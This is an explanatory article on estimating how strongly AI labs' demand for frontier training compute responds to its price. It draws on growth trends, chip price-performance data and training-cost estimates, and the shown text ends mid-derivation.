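# Estimating the price elasticity of demand for frontier AI training compute

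## What the elasticity measures and why it matters

The price elasticity of demand for frontier AI training compute is the percentage by which AI developers would increase the computation in their largest training runs if computation became 1% cheaper and nothing else changed. Economists have estimated price elasticities for many ordinary goods, from petrol to restaurant meals. Training compute is harder to study because only a few companies buy it at the largest scale, they rarely publish what they pay, and its price has been falling while almost everything else about the AI industry has also been changing.

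### What a lab buys, and why

A large language model is a mathematical function with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In a training run, a developer feeds the model text, cut into short pieces called tokens, and adjusts the parameters until the model predicts the next token well. Each addition or multiplication of decimal numbers in this process is one floating-point operation, or FLOP, and the total number of FLOPs in the run is the model's training compute.

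*A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (Hao and Merrill, 2026) uses the common approximation that training takes six operations per parameter per token. A model with one trillion parameters, trained on ten trillion tokens, would take about 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations (FLOP). Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs around 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, or 3 × 10<sup>22</sup> a year, and costs about $30,000, according to *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation. A single H100 at full speed would need 2,000 years to train the model, so developers link many thousands of chips together.

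Frontier training runs are the largest of their time, usually the top five or ten by compute. Their compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to the *Trends in AI* dashboard from the research group Epoch AI (updated November 2026). These runs use a lot of hardware and electricity. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (Morand, Névéol and Ligozat, 2025) estimates that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took 57 million chip-hours and 32.8 gigawatt-hours of electricity.

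A lab pays for a training run up front and hopes to earn the money back by selling access to the finished model. In Hao and Merrill's simplified account, each potential customer has a minimum quality below which the model is useless to them, so a better model attracts more customers and can command a higher price per token. More training compute improves quality, though with diminishing returns, and a bigger model also costs more to run for every token sold. The lab enlarges the run until a further increase would cost more than it earns. When compute gets cheaper, the lab chooses a larger run, and the elasticity measures how much larger for a given fall in price.

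Economists call the demand for training compute a derived demand because it depends on the expected sales of something else. A lab that comes to expect more customers will buy more compute even if the price has not changed. Labs also use chips for research experiments and for running finished models, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) treats these uses separately from training. When chips get cheaper, a lab can put the savings into any of the three, so the elasticity for the largest training runs may differ from the elasticity for AI chips in general.

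### The definition, and why 1 is the dividing line

Write P for the price of one FLOP and Q for the number of FLOP that labs buy for a frontier run. The elasticity is

$$\varepsilon = -\frac{P}{Q}\cdot\frac{dQ}{dP} = -\frac{d\ln Q}{d\ln P}$$

The minus sign turns the result into a positive number, since quantity rises when price falls. The second form is the slope of the demand curve on logarithmic axes, with its sign reversed. If the elasticity stays constant along the curve, a price fall from P₁ to P₂ multiplies the quantity by (P₁/P₂)<sup>ε</sup>. Spending is price times quantity, so the same price fall multiplies spending by (P₁/P₂)<sup>ε−1</sup>. Here is what happens when the price halves:

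| Elasticity | Compute bought | Total spending |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 times as much | falls by 29% |
| 1 | 2 times as much | unchanged |
| 2 | 4 times as much | doubles |

Labs buy more compute in every row. Whether they also spend more depends on the sign of the exponent ε − 1, which is negative when demand is inelastic (an elasticity below 1) and positive when it is elastic (above 1). For comparison, *5.3 Elasticity and Pricing*, from OpenStax's free economics textbook, lists elasticities of 0.20 for electricity, 0.35 for gasoline, 1.44 for computers and 2.27 for restaurant meals.

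Textbooks often compute elasticities with a different formula, the midpoint method, which divides each change by the average of its starting and ending values. OpenStax's *5.1 Price Elasticity of Demand and Price Elasticity of Supply* uses it throughout. The midpoint method and logarithms agree closely for small changes, but the gap widens as the changes get bigger. If the price halves and the quantity quadruples, the midpoint method gives 1.8 and logarithms give 2. Training compute has changed by factors of thousands, so logarithms are the better tool.

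An elasticity also depends on the period over which it is measured. The textbook's example is the 1973 oil embargo. In its stylised figures, the price roughly doubles, from $12 to $25 a barrel, and American consumption falls only from 17 to 16 million barrels a day, an elasticity of about 0.08. After ten years of home insulation and more economical cars, actual consumption was 15.3 million barrels a day, although the economy had grown by about a quarter. AI labs also take time to adjust, since a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, according to Epoch AI's figures. Their response to a price change could be far weaker within one quarter than over five years.

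### Moving along the curve and shifting it

Most of the difficulty in estimating the elasticity comes from the condition in its definition that nothing else changed. A demand curve gives the quantity buyers want at each price, with their incomes, tastes and expectations held fixed. A change in price moves buyers along the curve, while a change in anything else that affects their purchases shifts the curve, so they want a different quantity at the same price.

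In an example from OpenStax's *3.2 Shifts in Demand and Supply for Goods and Services*, buyers want 17 million cars at $22,000 each and 18 million at $20,000. This is a movement along the demand curve, with an elasticity of about 0.6. When incomes rise, the curve shifts, and buyers want 20 million cars at the same $20,000 price.

Suppose that both things happen in the same year, and that an analyst sees only the starting and ending figures: 17 million cars at $22,000, then 20 million at $20,000. Dividing the growth in quantity by the fall in price gives an elasticity of 1.7, so the analyst would conclude that demand is elastic and that price cuts raise spending on cars. In fact, the true response to price is a little over a third as strong, and price cuts lower spending. The risk of this mistake is larger with training compute, because its price has fallen while new capabilities, customers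 and investors were all arriving. Anything else that moves demand while the price is moving is called a confounder.

### What depends on the number

The oldest version of the question is in *The Coal Question* (1865), where the English economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more economical furnaces and engines would raise Britain's coal consumption. If each blast furnace burned less coal, iron would become cheaper, people would buy more of it, and the extra furnaces would more than use up the saving. In modern terms, if fuel is the only cost, this happens when the elasticity of demand for the product exceeds 1. Economists use "rebound" to mean the share of an efficiency saving that extra use cancels. For a small improvement, the rebound equals the elasticity, so an elasticity of 0.5 cancels half the saving and an elasticity of 2 turns the saving into an equally large increase in fuel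 use.

The argument applies most directly to AI chips when a new chip performs twice as many operations for the same price and electricity. A lab that left its training run unchanged would need half as many chips, and half the money and power. If its elasticity is 0.5, it enlarges the run somewhat but still uses 29% less of all three than before. If its elasticity is 2, it uses twice as much of each as before. Better training algorithms have a similar effect because they lower the price of effective compute, which is raw compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency.

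Other kinds of improvement have different thresholds. If an existing chip becomes cheaper but is otherwise unchanged, every extra FLOP still needs extra hardware and electricity, so the use of both grows at any elasticity above zero, while spending grows only at an elasticity above 1. If a chip becomes more energy-efficient and nothing else improves, the price of compute falls only in proportion to electricity's share of the cost. If that share were a tenth, electricity use would rise only at an elasticity above about 10. *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* (Hull and Sattath, 2026) analyzes a related case, a proposal to have cryptocurrency miners perform useful calculations. It finds a threshold close to 1 when electricity is the only cost and the mining subsidy is small, and adjusts the threshold when there are other costs.

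Industry leaders tend to assume that demand for AI is elastic enough for Jevons paradox to hold. Narayanan and Pace (2025), in *Will Neural Scaling Laws Activate Jevons’ Paradox in AI Labor Markets?*, quote Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella: "Jevons paradox strikes again!" Their model covers AI products, not the compute behind them. In it, demand is elastic only once AI can substitute well enough for human work, and the elasticity falls back towards 1 as AI takes over the market.

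Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute, not less*, written after the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained a strong model with unusually little compute, treats the analogy with coal cautiously because rebound varies by market. Efficiency has often raised total water use, while better fuel economy in cars has mostly cut costs. But it reaches Nadella's conclusion for different reasons, arguing that algorithmic progress makes larger runs more lucrative and that spending on AI compute rose more than a thousandfold while algorithms were improving quickly.

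That last piece of evidence is weaker than it looks, because resource use can grow even when demand is inelastic. If the elasticity is 0.5 and the price halves, the price fall alone raises compute 1.4-fold and lowers spending by 29%. But if labs also come to want twice as much compute at any given price, compute rises 2.8-fold and spending rises by 41%. Similarly, Morand and colleagues found that the energy use of training rose exponentially over a decade despite more efficient hardware, and read the pattern as consistent with rebound. It is equally consistent with weak rebound and a demand curve that kept shifting outward.

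The elasticity also matters for any policy that would slow frontier AI by making compute more expensive. If a tax doubled the price, labs would cut their largest runs by 29% at an elasticity of 0.5, by half at 1 and by three quarters at 2. Even the largest of these cuts is modest compared with the growth trend, because frontier training compute has been doubling every 5.2 months. If growth from other causes continued as before, a doubled price would delay the frontier by about 2.6 months at an elasticity of 0.5 and by a little over ten months at 2. The delay would happen once and would not lower the growth rate afterwards.

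A tax may not raise the price by its full amount, because buyers and sellers share it, and the less elastic side bears more. Cigarettes are the standard example of a tax that buyers mostly pay. Adult smokers have an elasticity of about 0.3, so a 10% price rise cuts smoking by only about 3%, and the tax raises a good deal of revenue. Sellers bear most of the tax when supply is less elastic than demand. A chipmaker with fixed production capacity and a wide profit margin might absorb much of a compute tax, which would leave labs little reason to train smaller models.

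### The missing measurement

As of December 2026, no published study directly estimates this elasticity for frontier training. Studies of related questions have often had to assume a value, and their assumptions differ on whether demand is elastic. *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity* (2026), a study of future energy use, sets the elasticity for AI computing between 0.2 and 0.7, on the grounds that compute and electricity make up a small part of the value of AI services. *The Economics of Proof-of-Useful-Work* (2026) expects demand for inference, the running of finished models, to be elastic, since lower prices make new uses worthwhile. Both arguments are plausible, but neither paper measures the elasticity.

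Hull and Sattath knew of no estimate for matrix multiplication, the operation at the core of AI training, so they turned to cloud-computing studies, which give elasticities both above and below 1. For the use of finished models, the *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) associates a 1% higher cost per task with 0.29% less use, a result it calls preliminary. The closest work on AI labs themselves is Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They estimate an elasticity of substitution, which describes how labs trade research compute against researchers as the relative price changes. This is related to the price elasticity but is not the same measure, and their estimates indicate either strong substitutes or strong complements, depending on how they define the compute input.

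Better data from the labs would help. Cunningham and colleagues list how AI companies divide their research spending among staff, data and different kinds of compute as one of the biggest unknowns that the companies could feasibly resolve. Until the companies release that data, researchers have to estimate the elasticity from the growth of training compute and the fall in its price, from occasions when the price jumped or differed between buyers, from measured responses in related markets, and from what a profit-seeking lab ought to do.

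## Measuring frontier training compute and its price

To compare the growth of training compute with the fall in its price, researchers have to estimate both, because AI labs rarely publish either. Most public figures come from Epoch AI, whose database covers more than 3,700 models. Many of its entries are rough, but an elasticity depends on growth rates, which are more reliable. If every estimate in a series is double the true value, the growth rate is still right, but errors that grow or shrink over time distort it.

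### Estimating one model's compute

If a developer reports a model's size and the amount of training data, researchers can count the operations with the rule of six per parameter per token. For a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its network on each token, they count only the active part. This is the preferred method in Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to how the database fills in missing figures. When a developer describes only its hardware, the calculation is

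$$\text{training compute} = \text{chips} \times \text{time} \times \text{peak speed} \times \text{utilisation}$$

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's advertised speed that the run achieves, typically 30–50% in large runs because chips spend time waiting for memory and for each other. OpenAI, for example, reported that its image model iGPT-L took about 2,500 V100-days, the equivalent of one V100 (an older Nvidia chip) running for 2,500 days. A V100 can perform 125 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so at an assumed utilisation of 30%, the run used about 8.1 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP.

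For labs that disclose neither, Epoch AI infers compute from test scores. It uses models whose compute is public to fit a curve relating compute to the score on each test, then reads off the compute that matches the undisclosed model's scores. When tested on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Because training algorithms improve, newer models get better scores from the same compute, so the method can overstate how much compute they used, which would make growth look too fast. Compute is even harder to estimate for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, because their scores also depend on the compute they use to answer.

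Each entry in the database has a confidence level. A "confident" figure should be within a factor of 3 of the truth nine times out of ten, a "likely" one within a factor of 10, and a "speculative" one within a factor of 31. The guide's example of a speculative estimate is GPT-4's training compute, which Epoch AI had to estimate from second-hand reports about the hardware and training time.

### From estimates to a growth rate

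To find a trend, Epoch AI plots the logarithm of each model's compute against its release date and fits a straight line:

$$\log_{10} C = a + b\,t$$

Here C is training compute, t is time in years, and 10<sup>b</sup> is the annual growth factor. For frontier language models since 2020, the slope b is 0.7, or about 5x growth a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 4x to 6x according to Epoch AI. At that pace, the training compute of the five largest language models at any given time has grown roughly 10,000-fold since 2020.

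A longer series covers notable AI models since 2010. Epoch AI summarises the growth in their training compute as 4.4x a year, although the regression table on the same page gives 4.7x, with an interval of 4.3x to 5.2x. A model counts as notable if it is highly cited, sets a record on a recognised test, has historical importance or is widely used, so the 428 models in the series vary widely in training compute. In the summer of 2025, the series included both Grok 4, a language model from Elon Musk's company xAI, and a Google DeepMind weather model that took about 50,000 times less compute. The frontier series is the better guide to frontier demand because developers of weather models are not seeking the largest possible training run.

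Even the frontier trend depends on which models are counted. Counting the top five or the top ten makes little difference, but including outliers matters more. In a 2024 analysis, Epoch AI found that the training compute of frontier models of all kinds grew 4.2x a year after 2018, but only 3.3x with two versions of AlphaGo included. AlphaGo plays the board game Go, and most of its training compute went into simulating games. For the ten largest language models, compute grew 5.0x a year after mid-2020, with a wide interval of 3.1x to 7.3x.

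The same analysis includes a simple check of the growth rate. GPT-3, the largest model in mid-2020, used about 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP in training. Growth of 4x a year from there would give a run of 1 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP by the release of GPT-4 in March 2023, and growth of 5x would give 3 × 10<sup>25</sup>. The estimate for GPT-4 is 2 × 10<sup>25</sup>, between the two.

### The largest known runs

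The largest training run with a public estimate is still Grok 4, from July 2025, at about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. xAI's Grok 3, at 3.5 × 10<sup>26</sup>, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, at 2.1 × 10<sup>26</sup>, come next in Epoch AI's list, both from February 2025. If the record had kept growing 5x a year after Grok 4, it would be near 5 × 10<sup>27</sup> in December 2026. Labs may well have trained models that large, but they have not published figures that would confirm it. The most recent part of the trend is therefore the least certain, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) acknowledges "limited data for closed frontier models beyond early 2025".

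Much of the earlier record is guesswork too. In mid-2025, Epoch AI listed 33 models that it believed had used more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. It rated nine of the estimates as high-precision, 14 as low-precision and ten as speculative. Eight of the speculative entries had no number, and Epoch inferred that those models had crossed the threshold from their performance and their developers' resources. It later raised its estimate for GPT-4.5 from 6.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> to 2.1 × 10<sup>26</sup>, more than threefold, and lowered its figure for Grok 3, which it had rated high-precision, by about a quarter.

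An error of that size in the estimate for a single model has a modest effect on a trend that spans a factor of 10,000, but it matters much more over a short period. If an analyst compared only two record-holders, released two years apart, and one estimate were wrong by a factor of 3, the annual growth factor would be wrong by a factor of 1.7.

### More chips, longer runs and faster chips

Epoch AI has also divided the growth of frontier compute since 2018 into its physical sources. Epoch AI fitted a separate trend to each, with the following results:

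| Source of growth | Annual growth | 10th to 90th percentile | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69x | 1.50x–1.91x | 41% |
| Length of training | 1.53x | 1.37x–1.71x | 33% |
| Speed of each chip | 1.41x | 1.36x–1.48x | 27% |

Each share is the logarithm of one growth rate divided by the sum of all three logarithms. The three rates multiply to 3.6x a year, less than the same study's direct estimate of 4.2x for compute. The two differ because developers disclose different facts about different models, so each trend comes from a different sample.

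In the table, more chips and longer runs reflect higher spending, while faster chips reflect a mix of higher spending and a lower price per FLOP. A lab that wants to double the size of its run can rent twice as many chips, rent the same chips for twice as long, or rent chips that are twice as fast and cost twice as much per hour. In each case its bill doubles and the price of a FLOP stays the same. Faster chips lower that price only to the extent that their speed rises more than their cost. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's recent GB300 has about 200 times the performance of its P100 from 2016 but costs about 5.5 times as much after inflation, so performance per dollar rose only about 37-fold.

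Longer training is also hard to classify, because a lab that rents its chips pays for every extra month, while one that owns them can extend a run without buying anything, although it gives up other uses of the chips. Epoch AI expects that training times could stop lengthening after 2027. Labs would then need to add chips faster to keep compute growing at the same rate.

### The final run and the research behind it

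All these figures count only the final training run, the one that produces the released model. Before it, a lab runs experiments at smaller scales, generates artificial training data and trains models it never releases. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated how much this adds. Two Chinese AI companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their research compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Denain and Wu compared this spending with the estimated cost of training the models each company released about a quarter later, and added an earlier estimate for OpenAI.

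Final training runs made up 9.6% of research compute spending at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. The MiniMax figure depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training cost could be from $5 million to $51 million. Without its video models, MiniMax's share drops to about 12%. The broad agreement between the companies is informative because they differ greatly in size. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, while the other two spent $141 million and $216 million over a year.

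An earlier paper, *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024), suggested a smaller gap. It assumed that developing a model takes between 1.2 and 4 times the compute of its final run, which would put the final run's share at 25–83%. It counted the work that led to one model, whereas Denain and Wu counted everything a company's researchers do. Denain and Wu's figures also measure spending rather than compute. Because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs, the final run's share of FLOP is probably somewhat higher than its share of spending.

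The choice can reverse the apparent direction of demand. Epoch AI estimates that the final training run of GPT-5, released in August 2025, used less compute than that of GPT-4.5, released six months earlier. Each earlier GPT generation had used about a hundred times more compute than the last, and continuing that pattern would have required about 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* Measured only by its flagship runs, OpenAI's demand for compute fell, but its research compute spending was on course to grow from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, and the total compute behind GPT-5 was probably higher than for GPT-4.5.

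Reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives a reward for success, complicates the count further. Epoch AI includes the base model's compute in its totals, so it lists DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on DeepSeek-V3, at 4.0 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and V3 at 3.4 × 10<sup>24</sup>. The additional training raised the total by less than a fifth. Where labs have since expanded reinforcement learning, a count that includes only the base model misses more of the demand.

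Total research compute would be a better quantity than final-run compute for estimating how labs respond to price, because labs can move chips between experiments and final runs as their needs change. But public data on research compute covers only a few companies and short periods, while the final-run series goes back more than a decade. The two grow at the same rate if the final run's share of research compute stays constant. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's total computing power, including what it uses to serve customers, grew about 4x a year in 2024 and 2025. Reassuringly, this is close to the trend in training runs.

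### The price of computing power

The most detailed measure of price uses Epoch AI's data on AI chip sales from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025. For every quarter, it divides the combined performance of all the chips sold by the money that buyers spent on them:

$$\text{performance per dollar} = \frac{\sum_i \text{performance}_i \times \text{units}_i}{\sum_i \text{price}_i \times \text{units}_i}$$

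A chip's performance is its peak operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. An H100 performs about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its performance is 1.6 × 10<sup>16</sup>. At $30,000, that is around 5 × 10<sup>11</sup> bit-operations per second for each dollar. The series covers 24 chips, each with a representative purchase price from around the time it began shipping in volume. Only the H100 has a separate price for each year, which falls from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025. All spending is in 2025 dollars, adjusted for consumer inflation.

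Chips with more sales count for more in the average, as the figures for the last quarter of 2025 illustrate:

| Chip | Performance per dollar (H100 in 2025 = 1) | Spending in the quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GB300 | 2.33 | $32.0 billion |
| Nvidia GB200 | 1.76 | $15.5 billion |
| Google TPU v6e | 5.88 | $1.6 billion |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 4.38 | $1.3 billion |
| Nvidia H100/H200 | 1.00 | $0.6 billion |
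| Others | 2.42 | $9.0 billion |

Google's chip offers by far the best value in the table, but it accounts for under 3% of the spending, so the average comes to 2.3, almost the same as the GB300's. In the first quarter of 2023 the average was 0.92.

A straight line fitted to the logarithms of the 12 quarterly figures gives growth in performance per dollar of 49% a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%, or 45% a year without the inflation adjustment. The first and last quarters alone imply only about 40%, because the average dipped after the first quarter and the fitted line starts from a lower level. Performance per dollar rose just 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB200 and GB300. The 49% figure therefore largely reflects one product launch. Its confidence interval is based only on the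 scatter of the quarterly figures, so it doesn't account for how different the next launch might be.

The growth ratio is therefore more sensitive to uncertainty about price than about quantity. It divides the logarithm of compute growth by the logarithm of price-performance growth. Replacing 5x compute growth with 4x or 6x changes the numerator by at most 14%, while moving from the central price-performance estimate to either end of its interval changes the denominator by about a quarter.

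The average also covers all buyers of AI chips, including buyers of the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip with about a third of the H100's performance per dollar. Frontier labs tend to adopt new chips early, so their price of compute may fall sharply when a new generation ships, while the industry average falls gradually as sales of older chips decline. Chips also take weeks or months to install, so they appear in sales data before labs can use them.

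### Why a chip's price is not the price of a FLOP

Labs care about useful training per dollar, and peak performance per dollar is only a proxy for it. The price series and the compute series also treat number precision differently. Epoch AI's estimates of training compute count every operation equally, whether it uses 32-bit or 8-bit numbers, while the price series multiplies operations by their number of bits. If a lab switches from 16-bit to 8-bit training on a chip that runs 8-bit operations twice as fast, its recorded training compute can double for the same money, but the price series does not change. If frontier labs had made this switch gradually over three years, FLOP per dollar would have grown by about 88% a year rather than 49%.

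Changes in utilisation can raise or lower the estimate. Among the 22 models for which Epoch AI had figures, utilisation rose about 1.1x a year, which would raise the 49% to 64%. Reinforcement learning lowers utilisation, because the model spends much of its time generating attempts, which leaves chips partly idle. Denain and Wu assume utilisation of 15–35% for ordinary training but only 5–20% for reinforcement learning, and as low as 1–10% in their appendix. If a lab moved half its budget from training at 25% utilisation to reinforcement learning at 10%, it would get 30% fewer FLOP for the same money.

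Peak specifications can also miss real improvements. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6x in a year, while peak computing capacity grew 2.6x. That comparison is for running models, and the gap may differ for training.

The price of compute also includes the chipmaker's profit. Cottier and colleagues put the manufacturing cost of an H100 at about $5,300, less than a fifth of its price. A demand curve should use the full price buyers pay, but that price reflects Nvidia's commercial decisions as well as its engineering. If Nvidia charges more when demand is strong, the price is partly a result of the demand it is supposed to explain.

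Google and Amazon mostly use their own chips in-house or rent them out, so these chips have no comparable sale price. Epoch AI values them at what the companies pay their manufacturing partners, which overstates the performance per dollar available to an outside buyer. This affects the level of the performance-per-dollar series more than its growth. For the A100, H100, GB200 and GB300, which Nvidia sells at market prices, performance per dollar grew about 46% a year between the first and last quarters, compared with 40% for all chips. Manufacturing cost is arguably the wrong price even for Google, because when it trains a model on its own chips, it gives up the rent a cloud customer would have paid for them.

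Chips are also only part of the cost. On average, Cottier and colleagues attribute 44% of the cost of a training run's hardware and energy to the AI chips, 29% to the rest of the servers, 17% to the network between them and 9% to energy. In the extreme case where chips improved by 49% in a year and the other costs per FLOP stayed the same, the total cost of a FLOP would fall by only 14%, compared with the 33% implied by the chip series alone.

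### Buying, renting and amortising

The price of a chip is what a lab pays to own it for good, but a training run uses it for a few months. One way to price that use is the rental market. Denain and Wu convert FLOP into dollars with the formula

$$\text{cost} = \frac{\text{FLOP}}{\text{peak speed} \times \text{utilisation} \times 3600} \times \text{price per chip-hour}$$

For the H800, a version of the H100 made for China, they assume a peak speed of 9.89 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second and a rent of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. At 25% utilisation and $2 an hour, a run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP costs about $2.2 million. Across their main ranges for utilisation and rent, the same run could cost $1.2 million to $5.6 million.

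Rents matter because OpenAI and Anthropic get most of their compute from cloud companies. Rents do not always follow the purchase price of chips. In the first months of 2026, the hourly price of renting AI chips rose by about 30%, which Epoch AI links to tight supply and aggressive buying by these two labs. If chip performance had improved by 49% over the same period, the price of a FLOP would have fallen by only 13%. But large labs negotiate private contracts, so the market rate may be quite different from what they pay.

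For labs that own their hardware, Cottier and colleagues calculate an amortised cost, the value that the chips lose during the run:

$$\text{cost} \approx \text{value per chip} \times \frac{\text{chip-hours}}{8760} \times r\ln 10$$

There are 8,760 hours in a year, and r is the rate at which hardware loses value, measured in powers of ten per year. They set r to 0.14, the long-run rate of improvement in chip price-performance, reasoning that a chip loses value because better ones arrive. The last term is then about 32% a year.

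With their standard allowances for the server and the network, a $30,000 H100 costs about $60,500. A 32% annual loss of value then works out at about $2.20 an hour before energy, which is within Denain and Wu's range of rents. Under this formula, faster progress raises the hourly cost of an existing chip because the chip becomes outdated sooner, even though the next chip is cheaper per FLOP. If hardware lost value in line with the recent 49% improvement, the hourly cost would be about a quarter higher. The calculation omits interest on the money invested in the hardware, which would raise the cost further.

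### What labs spend on a training run

Cottier and colleagues used this method to estimate how fast training costs have grown. They estimated the amortised cost of hardware plus the cost of energy for 41 models released between late 2015 and the end of 2023, each among the ten largest of its time. Costs grew 2.4x a year from 2016, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.0x to 2.9x. The most expensive training run was GPT-4's, at about $40 million. Buying the hardware OpenAI used for it would have cost about $800 million. The amortised cost is much lower because a training run takes up only a small part of a cluster's useful life.

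As a check, the study also estimated costs using cloud rental prices. These costs were about twice as high on average but grew at almost the same rate, 2.5x a year. The cost of buying the hardware outright also grew 2.5x a year. The choice of how to value Google's in-house chips mattered much more. Estimates for one of them, the TPU v4, ranged from $2,200, based on manufacturing cost, to $12,100, based on similar Nvidia chips, and the study used a figure in between. Excluding all models trained on Google's chips raised the growth estimate to about 2.9x a year.

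Costs estimated by different methods are risky to compare. At an amortised cost of $40 million, GPT-4's training delivered about 5 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP per dollar. The rental calculation for the H800, which Denain and Wu applied to models released mostly in 2025, gives slightly less, but it combines a market rent with a cautious assumption about utilisation. This difference in method hides years of hardware progress, so comparing the two figures directly would wrongly suggest that compute had not become any cheaper.

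Epoch AI now puts growth in training costs at 3.5x a year, though its *Data on AI Models* (2025) still used 2.4x as recently as September 2025. Over five years, 2.4x a year multiplies spending by 80 and 3.5x a year by 525. Part of the difference may come from the older study's sample, which ended in 2023 and included game-playing and image models, but the dashboard with the new figure gives no method or interval. The new figure is also close to 3.4x, which is 5x growth in compute divided by 1.49x growth in performance per dollar. If Epoch AI derived it that way, it adds no independent evidence about spending.

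Other evidence on recent spending is mixed. Dror Poleg's data dashboard, which uses Epoch AI's cost estimates, showed in July 2026 that the most expensive known training run had cost about ten times as much as GPT-4. That implies growth of only 2x a year since March 2023, but the record can rise only when someone can estimate the cost of a newer model, and the labs now disclose very little. Epoch AI estimates that the labs' total compute spending is growing faster, by 4x a year at Anthropic and 3x at OpenAI, but these totals include the cost of serving customers, which can grow quickly even if training budgets do not.

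## Splitting growth into spending and price

The compute in a training run equals the money spent on it multiplied by the number of FLOP that each dollar buys. With C for training compute, S for spending and A for price-performance in FLOP per dollar (the inverse of the price P),

$$C = S \times A$$

This is true by definition, for a single run or for a whole industry. Annual growth factors multiply in the same way, so their logarithms add. Writing g for the natural logarithm of an annual growth factor,

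$$g_C = g_S + g_A$$

According to Epoch AI, spending on frontier training grows 3.5x a year and chip price-performance grows 1.49x. Together they imply 5.2x annual growth in compute, close to the 5x observed. In logarithms, spending contributes 1.25 and price-performance 0.40, so about three quarters of the growth comes from spending and one quarter from cheaper compute. The match is only weak evidence that these figures are right, because Epoch AI may have derived its spending figure from the other two.

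Chip sales allow a cleaner check because one dataset records both spending and the performance it bought. In Epoch AI's table, quarterly spending on AI chips rose about 16-fold between the first quarter of 2023 and the last quarter of 2025, from $3.8 billion to $60.1 billion. Performance per dollar rose 2.5-fold, so buyers acquired about 40 times as much computing power per quarter. Measured in logarithms, spending again accounts for 75% of the growth. These sales include chips for serving customers as well as for frontier training, but they show a similar split without relying on estimates of training cost.

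Spending by individual labs supports the same conclusion. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. If Anthropic's compute spending grows 4x a year and OpenAI's 3x, and both labs get the industry's average improvement in price, Anthropic's total compute grows about 6x a year and OpenAI's about 4.5x.

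### The growth ratio

Dividing the growth of compute by the growth of price-performance gives the growth ratio:

$$R = \frac{g_C}{g_A} = \frac{\ln 5}{\ln 1.49} = \frac{1.61}{0.40} \approx 4.0$$

If only price had changed, the elasticity would be −4, meaning that a 1% price fall would raise purchases by 4%. Demand for training compute would then be far more elastic than demand for restaurant meals.

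Substituting the identity into the ratio shows why this reading is suspect:

$$R = 1 + \frac{g_S}{g_A}$$

As long as compute is getting cheaper, the ratio exceeds 1 whenever spending rises for any reason, so a ratio above 1 is not evidence that demand is elastic.

The ratio is also imprecise. It falls from 5.2 to 3.2 as price-performance growth rises from 36% to 66% a year, the bounds of its 90% confidence interval. Varying compute growth across Epoch AI's interval of 4x to 6x changes the ratio less, from 3.5 to 4.5. If the two errors are independent, the combined range is about 3.0 to 5.3.

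The choice of price series can matter more than either interval. The table keeps compute growth at 5x a year and changes only the measure of price-performance:

| Measure of price-performance | Annual growth | Growth ratio |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips, adjusted for inflation | 1.49x | 4.0 |
| AI chips, not adjusted for inflation | 1.45x | 4.3 |
| AI chips, with utilisation rising 1.1x a year | 1.64x | 3.3 |
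| AI chips, if labs moved from 16-bit to 8-bit training over three years | 1.88x | 2.5 |
| Whole cluster and energy, if only the chips improved | 1.17x | 10 |

The last two rows are hypothetical extremes, but they show how far the answer depends on what counts as the price of a FLOP.

Another approach is to infer the price from older series for compute and spending. Epoch AI found that the compute of the ten largest models grew 4.17x a year from 2018, and Cottier and colleagues found that training costs grew 2.4x a year. Dividing compute growth by cost growth gives price-performance growth of 1.74x a year, which implies a growth ratio of about 2.6. These estimates are rough because the cost series runs from late 2015 to the end of 2023 and the two samples contain different models. Across the 90% interval for cost growth, 2.0x to 2.9x, the ratio ranges from 1.9 to 3.9. Excluding models trained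 on Google's chips from the cost series also raises the ratio to roughly 3.9.

For the same period, the chip price-performance trend that Cottier and colleagues use for depreciation is only 1.38x a year, which would put the ratio at 4.4. That trend covers 32-bit arithmetic and excludes the one-time gains from lower-precision formats. Labs did get those gains, so the price of a FLOP plausibly fell faster, which would make the ratio lower.

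### When the demand curve is moving

To turn the growth ratio into an elasticity, an analyst has to know how much demand would have grown at an unchanged price. Suppose that labs' demand for compute has a constant elasticity ε:

$$C = D \times P^{-\varepsilon} = D \times A^{\varepsilon}$$

Here D stands for everything other than price that affects demand, such as expected sales, new capabilities and the supply of investors' money. In growth rates, this becomes

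$$g_C = \varepsilon\, g_A + g_D$$

and dividing by the growth of price-performance gives

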